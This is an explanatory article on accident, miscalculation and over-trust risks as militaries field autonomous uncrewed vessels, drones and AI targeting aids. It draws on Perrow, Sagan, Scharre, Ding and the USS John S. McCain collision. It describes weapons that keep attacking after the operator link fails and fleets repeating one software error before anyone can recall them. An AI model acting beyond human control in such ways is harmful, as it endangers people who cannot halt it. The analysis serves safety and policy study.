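# Accident, miscalculation and over-trust as militaries adopt autonomous and uncrewed systems

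## Autonomous and uncrewed systems, and why inexperience with them worries analysts

An uncrewed system is a vehicle or vessel with nobody aboard, steered by a remote operator or by its own software. Armed forces use these systems in the air, at sea and on land to scout, carry supplies, clear mines and attack. By late 2026, armed forces were fielding them faster than they were gaining experience in operating them. They were also adopting AI software that sorts intelligence and recommends targets to the people who order strikes. Analysts warn of accidents, misread encounters, algorithms that fail in conditions their designers did not anticipate, and people who trust a machine's output too much. They disagree about how serious these dangers are, and loosely used terms make the disagreement harder to follow.

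### How a crewless boat works

Under remote control, a person makes the choices and the machine carries them out. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) uses the term "remotely operated platform" only for a craft that an operator actively controls from somewhere else. An automated machine performs a fixed routine under rules that engineers wrote beforehand, as an autopilot does when it holds a heading. An autonomous system uses its own sensing and software to carry out a task without a person directing each step. The line between automation and autonomy is blurred, and one vessel may use all three methods on a single voyage.

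One example is Seahawk, a medium-sized prototype from the American company Leidos. According to a company press release in Seapower Magazine, *Leidos autonomy earns its place at RIMPAC and with carrier strike group* (2026), it has operated with the group of warships around the aircraft carrier USS Theodore Roosevelt. A boat of this class typically carries radar, cameras, satellite navigation and a receiver for the identification signals that merchant ships broadcast. In the sensing step, its software merges these inputs into a list of nearby objects, each with a position, course and speed. To decide what to do, the software projects each course forward and calculates how close the other vessel will pass, and when. Suppose a freighter is closing from the right. Under the international collision regulations, when two powered vessels cross, the one with the other on its starboard (right-hand)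 side must keep clear, so the software picks a turn or a cut in speed that takes the boat behind the freighter. It then acts by sending that choice to the rudder and engines. The cycle repeats with fresh readings, because the freighter may turn as well.

When a remotely controlled boat meets a freighter, an operator on a ship or ashore looks at the radar picture and decides how the boat should turn. A boat with simple automation follows a line of waypoints, and someone has to step in when the freighter appears. On an autonomous boat, the software handles the encounter alone. Errors can occur at any stage. For example, a camera may miss a low fishing boat in the glare, or the software may get the freighter's course right but apply the wrong navigation rule.

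Remote control and human supervision both depend on a radio link. *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls this link a tether. Jamming, terrain, distance or the curve of the Earth can cut it, and most of today's uncrewed systems then crash or drift off course. Designers can program a fallback. An uncrewed boat, for example, can stop, hold its course, return to an agreed point or carry on with its mission. All of these options have drawbacks. A stopped boat is a hazard to shipping and easy to capture, and nobody can recall a boat that carries on.

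The choice matters most if the boat has weapons. Some manufacturers already sell autonomy that takes over when the operator loses contact. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes a module from the Ukrainian firm TAF Drones that guides a drone to its target after the link fails. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, argued in April 2026 that lost communications are the strongest military case for autonomy and also the point of greatest danger, since no human fail-safe remains. The 2012 version of the US Department of Defense's directive explicitly barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from picking new targets by themselves when communications fail. The 2023 revision omits that rule. It has a more general requirement that a weapon unable to finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended must break off or get further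 input from an operator, and only breaking off is possible when the link is down.

It is hard for outsiders to judge how all this applies to the boat now at sea with the Roosevelt group. *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?*, published in November 2026 by the trade publication Shephard, discusses what happens to the drones if the ship controlling them is lost, and notes that the US Navy has disclosed neither the vessel nor its payload.

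### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human input. The Israeli Harpy, for example, is a loitering munition, a small uncrewed aircraft that circles over an area until it detects radar emissions and then dives on their source. People choose where and when to launch it, but nobody approves the particular radar it hits.

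The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* classifies weapons by the role of the human operator. In a semi-autonomous weapon, which has a "human in the loop", the operator selects the targets and the weapon may track and home in on them. With a "human on the loop", the weapon selects its own targets while an operator watches and can halt it. With the human "out of the loop", the weapon runs without that supervision. The classification does not depend on technical sophistication, so a crude weapon can be more autonomous than a very advanced one.

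A decision-support system, such as Israel's Gospel, gathers information and recommends actions for people to approve. According to Wood and colleagues, Gospel uses drone footage, intercepted communications and surveillance data to locate buildings, bridges, tunnels and other structures as possible targets. Israel says that a human operator must approve any destructive action before the coordinates go to a weapon. Unlike Harpy, Gospel therefore gives a person a chance to catch its mistakes before a strike, but the value of that safeguard depends on how carefully the person checks. It can fail through automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. It can also fail through over-trust, which is relying on a system more than its reliability warrants.

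Bondar and Mande dispute this division. They argue that software which combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and times the strike can "select and engage" in the same sense the American directive uses for weapons, and that officials should regulate it as a weapon. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in Just Security, favours tightening the existing categories and warns that people routinely conflate them. The dispute matters in practice because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days.

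Much of this technology has been in service for decades, including Aegis, the air-defence system on American warships; Patriot, its counterpart on land; the CAPTOR mine, which releases a torpedo at passing submarines; and the Mk 48 homing torpedo. Under defined conditions, Aegis and Patriot can select and attack targets without a person triggering each shot. ARI argues that newer systems differ in their software. The older systems have had some terrible accidents, but engineers wrote their software as explicit if-then rules, so they could trace why a given input produced a given output. Developers train newer systems on large sets of examples, and the resulting decision rules are hard for even the developers to read.

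Software trained on data is brittle, meaning that it works well in familiar conditions but fails sharply in unfamiliar ones. These failures usually result from distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Militaries that have operated Aegis and Patriot for decades therefore have experience with automated weapons, but only limited experience with how trained software fails.

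### The claim about inexperience

Thomas Shugart, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues in CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) that most militaries have little experience operating uncrewed systems. He concludes that the new benefits of these systems therefore come with new risks "of accidents, miscalculation, and inadvertent conflict".

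Accidents and miscalculation are separate dangers. An accident may be a collision, a crash or a case of fratricide (a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces). The Department of Defense says failures can come from human error, jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" as well as from software faults. Miscalculation is a decision based on a wrong reading of an opponent's actions, intentions or likely response. A navy that fires on a drifting drone boat because it mistakes it for an attacking one has miscalculated, even if all the equipment on both sides worked.

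In a note, Shugart distinguishes accidental from inadvertent escalation, either of which can lead to conflict. Accidental escalation starts with an accident or unplanned incident. His example is the Gulf of Tonkin in 1964, when bad weather and false radar returns persuaded American commanders that North Vietnamese torpedo boats were attacking. Inadvertent escalation starts with a deliberate act whose effect on the other side nobody foresaw, as when Germany marched through Belgium in 1914 without expecting Britain to declare war.

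Shugart also lists risks that other analysts had tied specifically to AI: brittle algorithms, arms races, threats to nuclear stability, and militaries trusting AI-driven systems too much. He expects these risks to grow as more uncrewed systems move from remote control to autonomy. He adds that faster decisions by machines, or by people advised by machines, could speed up a crisis.

Shugart treats the claim about inexperience as a premise and does not derive it from accident statistics. It appears in an executive summary that, according to one of his notes, was generated by a large language model and then lightly edited. He mainly wanted to propose confidence-building measures between the United States and China, which are agreed or unilateral practices, such as a rule for encounters at sea, that reduce mistrust and accidents, so he needed only to show that the risk was plausible. He also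 concedes that few major wars have begun by accident.

### Who had experience by late 2026

Since Shugart wrote in March 2024, the premise of inexperience has become less true of some countries than of others. Ukraine and Russia now have more practice with drones than any other armed forces have ever had. In July 2026, CSIS estimated that drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides. Ukraine fields around 400 types and uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. Most of that experience is with remote control, though. A single small attack drone typically needs three to six people, including a pilot, a sensor operator, an engineer and a commander who decides whether to strike. Bondar and Mande write that nobody has yet fielded a drone with full autonomy from launch to strike, and that Russia has come closest with its V2U. Later in the same paper they describe Russia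 as "already fielding fully autonomous systems", so even close observers have trouble saying how far autonomy has advanced at the front.

The US Navy is at an earlier stage with its larger uncrewed boats. *US Navy deploys unmanned maritime drone to support carrier strike group* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Roosevelt group, which deployed on 8 October, was the first American carrier group to deploy with a sizeable uncrewed surface vessel. Over the summer, a smaller drone boat, the Corsair, had rescued the two-man crew of a downed helicopter in the Strait of Hormuz, and uncrewed underwater vehicles had cleared mines there. In late September, the Navy announced plans to order 30 medium vessels, ten from each of three companies. *Navy Orders 30 Drone Ships* (Trevithick, 2026) called this an important step in a field where the Navy had persistently struggled. A month later, *US Navy wants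 more visible role for drone boats* (Seck, 2026) reported that key questions remained about how the Navy meant to use them.

The Pentagon is also moving quickly to fund and organise autonomous warfare. It set up its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group late in 2025 with $225 million, and the budget request for fiscal year 2027 was roughly $54 billion, about 240 times as much. At the start of December, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on guidance for a new command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

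Lessons from Ukraine may not carry over to the ocean. Shephard reported that Admiral Daryl Caudle, the Navy's senior officer, contrasted the success of uncrewed systems on land in Ukraine with the problem of crossing 5,000 nautical miles of the Pacific.

China fits Shugart's description best, although the evidence is older. Timothy Ditter of CNA, an American research organisation, surveyed China's programmes in September 2025. A state-owned company had tested a launcher for swarms of up to 200 drones in 2021, and in 2025 the armed forces reportedly flew the Jiu Tian, a large uncrewed aircraft that can release 100 to 150 smaller munitions. The Chinese military had also used drone swarms for reconnaissance in landing exercises. Ditter could not establish how autonomous the swarms were, and he thought it very much open to debate whether the newest systems, none of which had been used in a modern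 war, were ready for missions.

AI-assisted targeting has also spread. American forces used it in the 2026 war with Iran through the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting software. ARI cites reports that it sped up target production and reports of targeting errors in the same campaign.

### Where analysts divide

Analysts disagree about whether experience prevents accidents. Bondar and Mande want the United States to experiment with autonomy now, in its own exercises, because they argue that an armed force that waits will learn its lessons in the next war. The record of high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous technology with very few accidents through training, culture and procedure, supports their view. But according to normal accident theory, some accidents arise from interactions within a complex, tightly coupled system, without any single extraordinary failure,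 and practice may do little to prevent those. Collisions between American drone boats in tests in 2025 can be interpreted either as the result of inexperience or as a sign of problems that practice may not fix.

Analysts also disagree about whether algorithms work reliably in the field, where weather, terrain and a deceptive enemy differ from the training data. If they often fail there, people need to catch the errors, and ARI doubts that people can do so at the speed of current operations. Israel defends its Gospel targeting system by saying that an operator approves each strike.

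Shugart's report includes arguments both for and against the view that encounters between uncrewed systems make war more likely. He fears that an accident or a misreading could set off a US-Chinese crisis in which each side has reason to strike first. But he also describes uncrewed systems as lower-stakes platforms that could serve as a stabilising "half-rung" on the escalation ladder, and notes that autonomous navigation may reduce human error, the most common cause of collisions at sea.

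## The case that some accidents cannot be designed out

In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a few small faults, none of which was dangerous by itself. The sociologist Charles Perrow used that accident in *Normal Accidents* (1984) to develop a theory that systems of a certain kind will have accidents however hard people try to prevent them. Paul Scharre applied the theory to weapons in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a report for CNAS. He argues that design, testing and training make accidents rarer but cannot rule them out. He also thinks the remaining accidents could be far larger with an autonomous weapon than with one whose operator approves each target.

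### Complex interactions and tight coupling

Perrow sorts systems by how their parts interact and how tightly those parts are coupled. Interactions are complex when parts affect each other in ways designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. They are linear in a system such as an assembly line, where faults at different stages do not combine unexpectedly. Coupling is tight when steps follow each other quickly in a fixed order, with little spare time or material, so a failure spreads before anyone can step in.

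A system can be complex or tightly coupled without being both. In *Accidents, Normal*, a later encyclopedia entry, Perrow describes a dam as tightly coupled but linear, because people may be unable to stop it from giving way but they understand what is happening. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because another teacher can take a class and a dean can reverse a bad decision. Perrow expects normal accidents in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, such as nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft and weapon systems. By "normal" he means that the accident comes from the structure of the system, though it may still be very rare.

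At Three Mile Island, moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve in their line closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. The reactor then shut itself down. Pressure rose, a relief valve opened to let off steam and stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators found the closed valve after eight minutes and the stuck one after two hours and 20 minutes. In the meantime they cut back the flow of emergency cooling water, as they had been trained to do, which made matters worse. Perrow counts four failures, three of which had happened before. The staff could easily have dealt with any one of the four on its own.

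Perrow argues that adding safeguards, the natural response to such an accident, also adds parts that can fail and interact with the rest of the system. One of the four failures at Three Mile Island was in a newly installed safety device. The 1966 accident at the Fermi reactor in Michigan is an even plainer case. A piece of zirconium that engineers had added for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, according to *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011). Part of the core melted, and the reactor never recovered.

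Backups also protect less than they seem to when a single fault can disable them all, which engineers call a common-mode failure. Suppose two communication links each fail on one day in 100. If the failures are unrelated, both links will be down on one day in 10,000. If both run through a relay station that itself fails on one day in 1,000, both will be down on about 11 days in 10,000.

Perrow also saw a conflict over who should make decisions. Tightly coupled systems need quick decisions from the centre, because only the people at the top can see the whole system. But when a system's interactions are also complex, the operators near a fault need to decide on the spot, because only they can make sense of it. He saw no clear way to have both, short of a massive redesign that would reduce efficiency.

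### Sagan's nuclear close calls

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan searched formerly classified records of American nuclear operations for such accidents. He compared Perrow's theory with a rival theory based on high-reliability organisations and, according to Perrow, found the rival inadequate. Many of the incidents also appear in *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started a Nuclear War* by Alan Phillips, a physician and campaigner for nuclear abolition, who followed Sagan where accounts differed.

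On the night of 24 November 1961, the headquarters of the American bomber force lost contact with the country's air-defence command and with three early-warning radar sites. The links' routes were supposed to be independent, so an attack seemed plausible, and bomber crews across the United States started their engines. In fact all the routes ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated.

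Eleven months later, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. This triggered alarms at other bases in the area. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring error set off the alarm for nuclear-armed interceptors to take off instead. The aircraft were starting down the runway when someone drove out from the command centre and signalled them to stop.

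The crash of a B-52 bomber near Thule in Greenland in January 1968 fits the theory best. The air-defence command had three ways of checking that its radar station at Thule was intact: a direct radio link, a detector for nuclear explosions, and a radio relay through a bomber that circled nearby with nuclear weapons aboard. A fire forced the crew to bail out, and the bomber crashed on the ice seven miles from the base. The conventional explosives in its bombs went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. Phillips writes that the bomb designs of the time could not guarantee this. A nuclear blast would have cut both radio links and set off the detector, so the bomber that was there as a backup could have produced the same signals as a Soviet attack.

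Sagan added that organisations fail to learn from such events because their units, to protect their reputations and interests, hide mistakes or draw convenient lessons from them. He also argued that extra guards and checks can backfire by introducing common-mode errors, by leading people to leave the work to each other, and by making people feel protected enough to take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards, and the results supported two of the three. In *On the Brink*, a review for The American Scholar, Sagan gives the example of an American B-52 that flew from North Dakota to Louisiana in August 2007 with six nuclear-armed cruise missiles that its pilots believed to be conventional. Nobody had checked the missiles, because everyone assumed that someone else would.

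None of these incidents led to a nuclear explosion or a war, so they do not prove that a catastrophe was inevitable. Sagan concedes this in a passage reproduced in the blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, where he writes that the forces were less successful than the public knew but more successful than anyone should have expected. Still, failures kept happening in ways that planners had not considered. Slack usually kept them from escalating. There was time to drive a car onto a runway, and the bomber crews of 1961 had orders to wait.

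### Scharre's argument about autonomous weapons

Scharre worries that autonomous weapons remove this slack. To isolate the effect, he assumes that the weapon works properly and lawfully in most conditions, and compares it with one that has the same sensors and software but needs an operator's approval for each target. He then asks how much damage each could do after it starts to fail and before a person could correct it, which he calls the weapon's damage potential. This depends on the size of the warhead, the kind of target, how fast the weapon can attack, how much ammunition it has, the area it can reach, and the time between failure and correction.

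He illustrates this with weapons that home in on radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that the pilot has chosen. If its seeker mistakes a friendly radar for a hostile one, the pilot can decline to fire another. The Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours with the same kind of seeker, so it has more chances to find a wrong target, and its operators may be unable to recall those already in the air. Each Harpy can hit only one target, but a hypothetical reusable drone with several missiles, aloft for 8 to 24 hours, could repeat the error until its ammunition ran out. If a person had to approve each shot, the drone might still make one mistake, but the operator could then stop it. Scharre points out that even in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, operators who had failed to prevent a mistaken launch could still halt the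 battery afterwards.

A fleet makes the problem worse because drones of the same type run the same software and can all make the same mistake at once, which thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to do. Scharre gives the example of eight F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific. When they crossed the International Date Line, the onboard computers of all eight shut down, and the Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. Everyone knew the date line existed, but the testers had not caught its effect on the software.

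Testing cannot find every such flaw. According to figures Scharre cites, rigorous checking can reduce errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines of code. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even at that standard it would contain roughly 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Most may be harmless, but nobody can test every combination of conditions to find the harmful ones.

War makes this worse, because an enemy looks for conditions that the testers missed. Everyone at a nuclear plant wants it to run safely, but a weapon's opponents will jam it, send it false signals, break into its software, or learn its habits and exploit them. Scharre calls the last of these "behavioral hacking", which requires no access to the code, only enough observation to predict what the weapon will do. An ordinary error rate from a test range does not account for an opponent trying to cause errors.

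Finally, the two sides' systems can interact. Neither army will show the other its software, so neither can test how the systems will behave together. Each system may follow its rules correctly and still provoke a response from the other that neither side intended. Scharre fears a "flash war" that escalates faster than commanders can follow.

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) reached similar conclusions the same year in *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016). The paper describes how military aims conflict with safety. A commander may prefer radio silence to a link that would let an operator see the weapon going wrong, and may not want the weapon to behave too predictably, since the enemy could then counter it. John Borrie, a UNIDIR researcher who took part in the expert meeting that informed the paper,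 had spoken on catastrophic accidents in complex systems at an institute event in 2014. Scharre credits him with the further point that a weapon that stops obeying commands can cause trouble without attacking anything, because friendly forces have to keep out of its way, as they would with a minefield.

UNIDIR and Scharre disagree about the remedy. Scharre wants to keep a person in the loop wherever communications allow, because a pause for approval loosens the coupling between one attack and the next. UNIDIR doubts that this is enough, because automation changes the operator's job to supervising an opaque process and diagnosing surprises within seconds. UNIDIR warns that such operators could become scapegoats for machines they cannot reasonably be expected to understand.

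### A worked illustration

An example with invented numbers shows how the parts of damage potential combine. Suppose 200 drones each classify 5 objects an hour, the software wrongly labels 1 object in 1,000 as a target, every such label leads to an attack, and 6 hours pass before someone recalls the fleet. The expected number of wrongful attacks is:

200 drones × 5 classifications an hour × 6 hours × 1/1,000 = 6

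| One change to the example | Expected wrongful attacks |
|---|---|
| No change | 6 |
| 2,000 drones | 60 |
| 20 classifications an hour | 24 |
| 1 false target per 10,000 | 0.6 |
| Recall after 1 hour | 1 |

Because the factors multiply, an increase in one can cancel an improvement in another. If engineers make the software ten times more accurate and the armed forces then buy ten times as many drones, the answer is 6 again. Scharre makes a similar point about a weapon with a seemingly safe 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking friendly forces at each encounter. Over millions of encounters in a large campaign, it would produce hundreds of such attacks.

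The average also doesn't show the danger of running identical software on every drone. Suppose the drones make no mistakes on 99 missions out of 100, but on the hundredth they meet a new kind of decoy and misread one object in ten. The long-run average is still 6 false targets per mission, but the fleet picks out all 600 on a single day. Single-use drones would have enough ammunition to attack at most 200 of them, while drones with ten missiles each could attack practically all of them. Testers who saw only the ordinary missions would have recorded a perfect score. An operator who approved each attack and halted the fleet at the first mistake could keep the number of mistaken attacks close to one, but only if they noticed the mistake.

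### Two failures in the stock market

Scharre takes his main example of competing software from finance. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, lost nearly 10 percent of its value within minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission first traced this "flash crash" to an automated program that made sales in 20 minutes that would normally have taken several hours. High-speed trading algorithms reacted to the sale and drove prices down further. Other researchers disputed that account. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader with using algorithms to manipulate the market, and a senior official at another regulator held him at least partly responsible for the conditions behind the crash. The crash probably involved both an interaction that nobody planned and an adversary who exploited predictable software.

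Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost about $460 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012 because of a fault in its own systems. The SEC later found that technicians had installed new software on only seven of the firm's eight servers. The eighth still ran old code, which sent out millions of orders while trying to fill 212 from customers. Staff trying to fix the fault then removed the new software from the other seven servers, which spread the problem to them. The loss is evidence that a machine can repeat an error very quickly and that puzzled operators can make it worse. But because no rival's algorithm had to do anything unusual, it is weak evidence about how opposing systems interact.

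Markets have ways to recover from a crash that opposing armies lack. After 2010 American regulators strengthened "circuit breakers", rules that halt trading when a price falls too fast. These rules halted trading more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015. They work because every trader is subject to the same authority. Exchanges can also cancel some erroneous trades afterwards. Opposing armies have no common authority to call a halt, and nobody can undo a missile strike. Each side can build circuit breakers into its own weapons, but the side that stops first may be exposed if the other carries on.

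In other respects the comparison exaggerates the danger. Trading programs act in fractions of a second and can place millions of orders, whereas boats and drones take minutes or hours to reach each other and carry few weapons. That gives people more time to intervene, at least while the radio link holds. The market cases make a runaway exchange between autonomous weapons plausible, but they don't show how likely one is.

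### Whether anything could prove the theory wrong

Critics say that normal accident theory can explain any outcome. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* (Silvast and Kelman, 2013) concludes that the theory does not appear to be falsifiable, for two reasons. First, a long record without a normal accident never counts against the theory, because one could still happen. Second, whether an event counts as a normal accident depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the system. In the 2011 Fukushima meltdown, for example, a tsunami flooded the plant's backup generators. This looks like an external cause if the system is the plant, but like an unexpected interaction if the system includes the coast. Scharre counts the meltdown as a normal accident.

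Supporters have sometimes applied the theory more broadly than its author, Perrow, did. UNIDIR cites the Chernobyl disaster and the loss of two space shuttles as evidence that complex systems fail despite careful design, and Scharre also cites the shuttles. But Perrow writes that neither Chernobyl nor the loss of the shuttle Challenger was truly a system accident, because people made large, avoidable mistakes in both. In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Hopkins objects that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents, that its concepts are ill-defined, and that it has very limited relevance to policy.

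Perrow's theory also does not predict an accident rate, so a navy cannot use it to work out whether an autonomous boat will have more accidents than a remotely controlled one. Scharre acknowledges that designers of complex systems often cannot estimate a rate. He quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, who wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a space shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers.

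Dulac and colleagues accept much of Perrow's diagnosis but think his conclusion too pessimistic. They argue that he treats redundancy as the only way to make a system safer, when engineers can also remove hazards, simplify designs and loosen the coupling between parts. Engineers can limit the harm from an accident without foreseeing every possible cause. Ships, for example, carry lifeboats whatever might sink them. Similarly, a small weapons load, a short flight time and a narrow search area would each reduce the damage a drone could do.

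Silvast and Kelman defend the theory, arguing that engineers should learn and apply it even if it is a truism, because societies keep building dangerous systems as though it were false. Perrow says researchers can test its claim that complex and tightly coupled plants have more accidents of this kind than simpler ones, and he cites a 1999 study of the petroleum industry that supported the claim. He has also accepted contrary evidence. The date change to the year 2000 caused many small computer failures, but they did not combine into a large one, and he concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought.

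Scharre's argument depends less on Perrow than it first appears. Two hundred drones that never communicate are not tightly coupled, but if they run identical software, the same flaw can make them fail together, whether or not accidents in complex systems are inevitable. One can also estimate the potential damage without an accident rate, by counting the weapons in the air and the hours before anyone could recall them. Perrow would abandon, shrink or redesign systems whose failures could be catastrophic. Scharre does not propose a ban, but he holds that only a very strong military need would justify the risk of a fully autonomous weapon.

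## The case that accidents can be managed and that machines may err less than people

Some people who favour adoption reply to Perrow and Scharre that a well-run organisation can operate dangerous machinery for decades with very few accidents. Others point out that soldiers and sailors already make terrible mistakes, so a machine should be judged on whether it makes fewer.

### How carriers and submarines keep accidents rare

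An American aircraft carrier launches and lands jets on a short, crowded deck, close to fuel and bombs. Many of the deck crew are about 20 years old, and a large share leave each year. In the 1980s Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts of the University of California, Berkeley, studied carriers at sea to find out why serious accidents were rare despite these conditions. Their work helped found high-reliability theory.

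Carrier crews repeat the same tasks constantly, train together for months before a deployment and review small errors before they lead to large ones. Anyone on deck who sees a danger can stop a landing, whatever their rank. In quiet periods orders come down the normal chain of command, but when flying gets busy, decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem, who may be a junior sailor. Carriers seemed to combine central control with decisions on the spot by switching between the two, which Perrow doubted an organisation could do.

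The US Navy created its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, after USS Thresher sank on a deep-diving test in April 1963 with 129 people aboard. SUBSAFE covers only the parts that keep water out or bring a flooding submarine back to the surface. The shipyard must keep evidence of the material, work and inspection for each of those parts, and the Navy restricts how deep an uncertified submarine may dive. Independent engineers rule on any exception, so a manager facing a deadline cannot grant one alone. From 1915 to 1963 the Navy lost a submarine to causes other than combat about once every three years. In the next 50 years it lost only one, USS Scorpion in 1968, which did not have full SUBSAFE certification.

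The submarine record is impressive, but it covers a narrow hazard. In 2005 USS San Francisco hit an undersea mountain at high speed. One sailor died, but the hull held and the boat surfaced. SUBSAFE probably helped save the crew, but it doesn't deal with navigation, so it did nothing to prevent the collision.

It is harder to say how much good practice contributed on carriers. American naval aviation as a whole lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and 39 in 1996, but by then it had fewer aircraft, more reliable engines and safer flight decks.

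It is also unclear how far either example applies to war. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) points out that many of the military operations in these studies were not combat, so safety did not have to compete with other aims. A carrier pilot who makes a bad approach can usually go round and try again, but a crew operating a drone boat may first meet a hostile navy's drone boat in the middle of a crisis and get no second attempt. Nobody can calculate what an enemy will try the way an engineer can calculate the water pressure on a submarine's hull.

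### Ding on how militaries buy software

Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks that normal accident theory and high-reliability theory both focus on too late a stage, when a military already has a system in service. By then, he argues, officials and contractors have made most of the choices that matter. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps in which the concept stage accounted for 70 to 90 percent of safety-relevant decisions.

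His causal chain begins with what engineers call the waterfall model. Officials and a contractor fix the requirements, then engineers design the software, write it, test it and deliver it, in that order. The people who will use it mostly get their say during the final tests, when changing the basic design would cost too much. Ding argues that this leads to accidents in three ways:

- The controls are confusing, because nobody watched a tired sailor or soldier use them while the design could still change.
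- Some flaws stay hidden, because the developers do not know how people will use the system in the field.
- Other flaws come to light but stay in place, because fixing them would mean reworking the whole design.

In the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's software lost precision when it ran for a long time without a restart. Technical specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they did not expect anyone to run the computer for that long. Ding says that this was not a normal accident, because specialists understood the cause, and that a better safety culture in the Army would not have prevented it. The second claim goes a little too far, because a culture that made contractors and users share small anomalies quickly might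 have got the fix to Dhahran in time.

Ding tests the theory by comparing four American cases. Three are accidents: the cruiser Vincennes's shootdown of an Iranian airliner in 1988, the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the McCain collision. He deliberately chose accidents that other writers had explained by complexity or poor training, and looked for evidence that only his own theory would predict, such as a known flaw that more training could not have fixed. He also used interviews with developers, because official inquiries often leave developers out. The Navy's 153-page report on the Vincennes, for example, never mentions the company that developed its Aegis system.

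The fourth case went well. In August 2021 the US Air Force helped fly more than 120,000 people out of Kabul in 17 days, using planning software from its in-house unit, Kessel Run. The unit had developed the software in short cycles, with users trying each version. When the number of flights overloaded it, the team talked to users at the air operations centre and made several fixes within 12 hours. According to Ding, neither rival theory would have predicted this success, because the operation was complex and rushed and left no time to build up experience.

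Ding concedes that this was a single mission and that a failure would have done less harm than in the other three cases. An aircraft might have taken off without refuelling support and had to land somewhere that would not accept its passengers. A bigger weakness is that the comparison includes no waterfall system with a good safety record and no user-tested system with a bad one, so one can't tell how much the method of development changes the risk.

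Ding's remedy is also hard to reconcile with SUBSAFE, which keeps submarines safe partly by making changes slow and well documented. Kessel Run's strength was that it could change its software overnight. Fast changes suit flight-planning software, but a weapon that gets new software every week may no longer be the one that testers approved. Ding himself doubts that continuous updates are right for nuclear command and control.

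### The USS John S. McCain collision

On 21 August 2017 the American destroyer John S. McCain turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore. The ship's steering and engines were controlled through a touch-screen system from Northrop Grumman, which the Navy wanted partly because it let as few as three sailors run the bridge. Miller, Rose and colleagues, who investigated the collision for the American news organisation ProPublica in 2019, report that the system had raised 63 alerts that month, most of them about steering and quickly fixed. Because of staff shortages, the Navy had waived the requirement for a specialist technician on board, and the crew usually restarted the system when it had faults.

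At about 4:35 a.m., as the ship approached one of the world's busiest shipping lanes, there was another false alarm. The captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, no longer trusted the automated functions in crowded water and ordered the system into backup manual mode. In normal mode, sailors at both consoles had to confirm before steering passed from one to the other. Backup mode removed that step so that people elsewhere on the ship could take over if an attack destroyed the bridge.

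About 45 minutes later, Sanchez saw that the helmsman was struggling to manage both steering and speed. The helmsman had steered the ship by himself only six times. Sanchez told him to keep steering and gave control of the speed to a sailor at the next console. During the handover someone also moved the steering to that console, apparently without noticing. The only sign was a small box of green text on each screen. At 5:20:39 the helmsman called out that he had lost steering, although it still worked from the console beside him.

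His call interrupted the handover of the engines. A sailor had transferred control of one propeller shaft but not yet the other, and by the time the crew finished, the two shafts no longer changed speed together. An officer then ordered the ship to slow to 10 knots, but only the left shaft slowed. The right one kept turning at the rate for about 20 knots. Over the next 79 seconds the ship swung more than 45 degrees to the left. Sanchez could see from an indicator that the rudders were straight, and he could not understand why the ship was turning.

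The officers told sailors at a backup station in the stern to take over the steering. The stern and the bridge each had a large red button that brought control to the place where someone pressed it, but many of the crew believed it sent control to the stern. A sailor in the stern pressed the button at 5:23:01. A few seconds later a sailor on the bridge, trying to help, pressed the other one and took control back. The stern regained it at 5:23:27, too late to turn the ship away. At 5:23:58 the tanker's bow tore a 28-foot hole in the destroyer's left side, and a sleeping compartment flooded in less than a minute. Ten sailors died and another 48 were injured. The Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* estimates the damage at over $223 million and records that the ship did not return to operations until June 2020.

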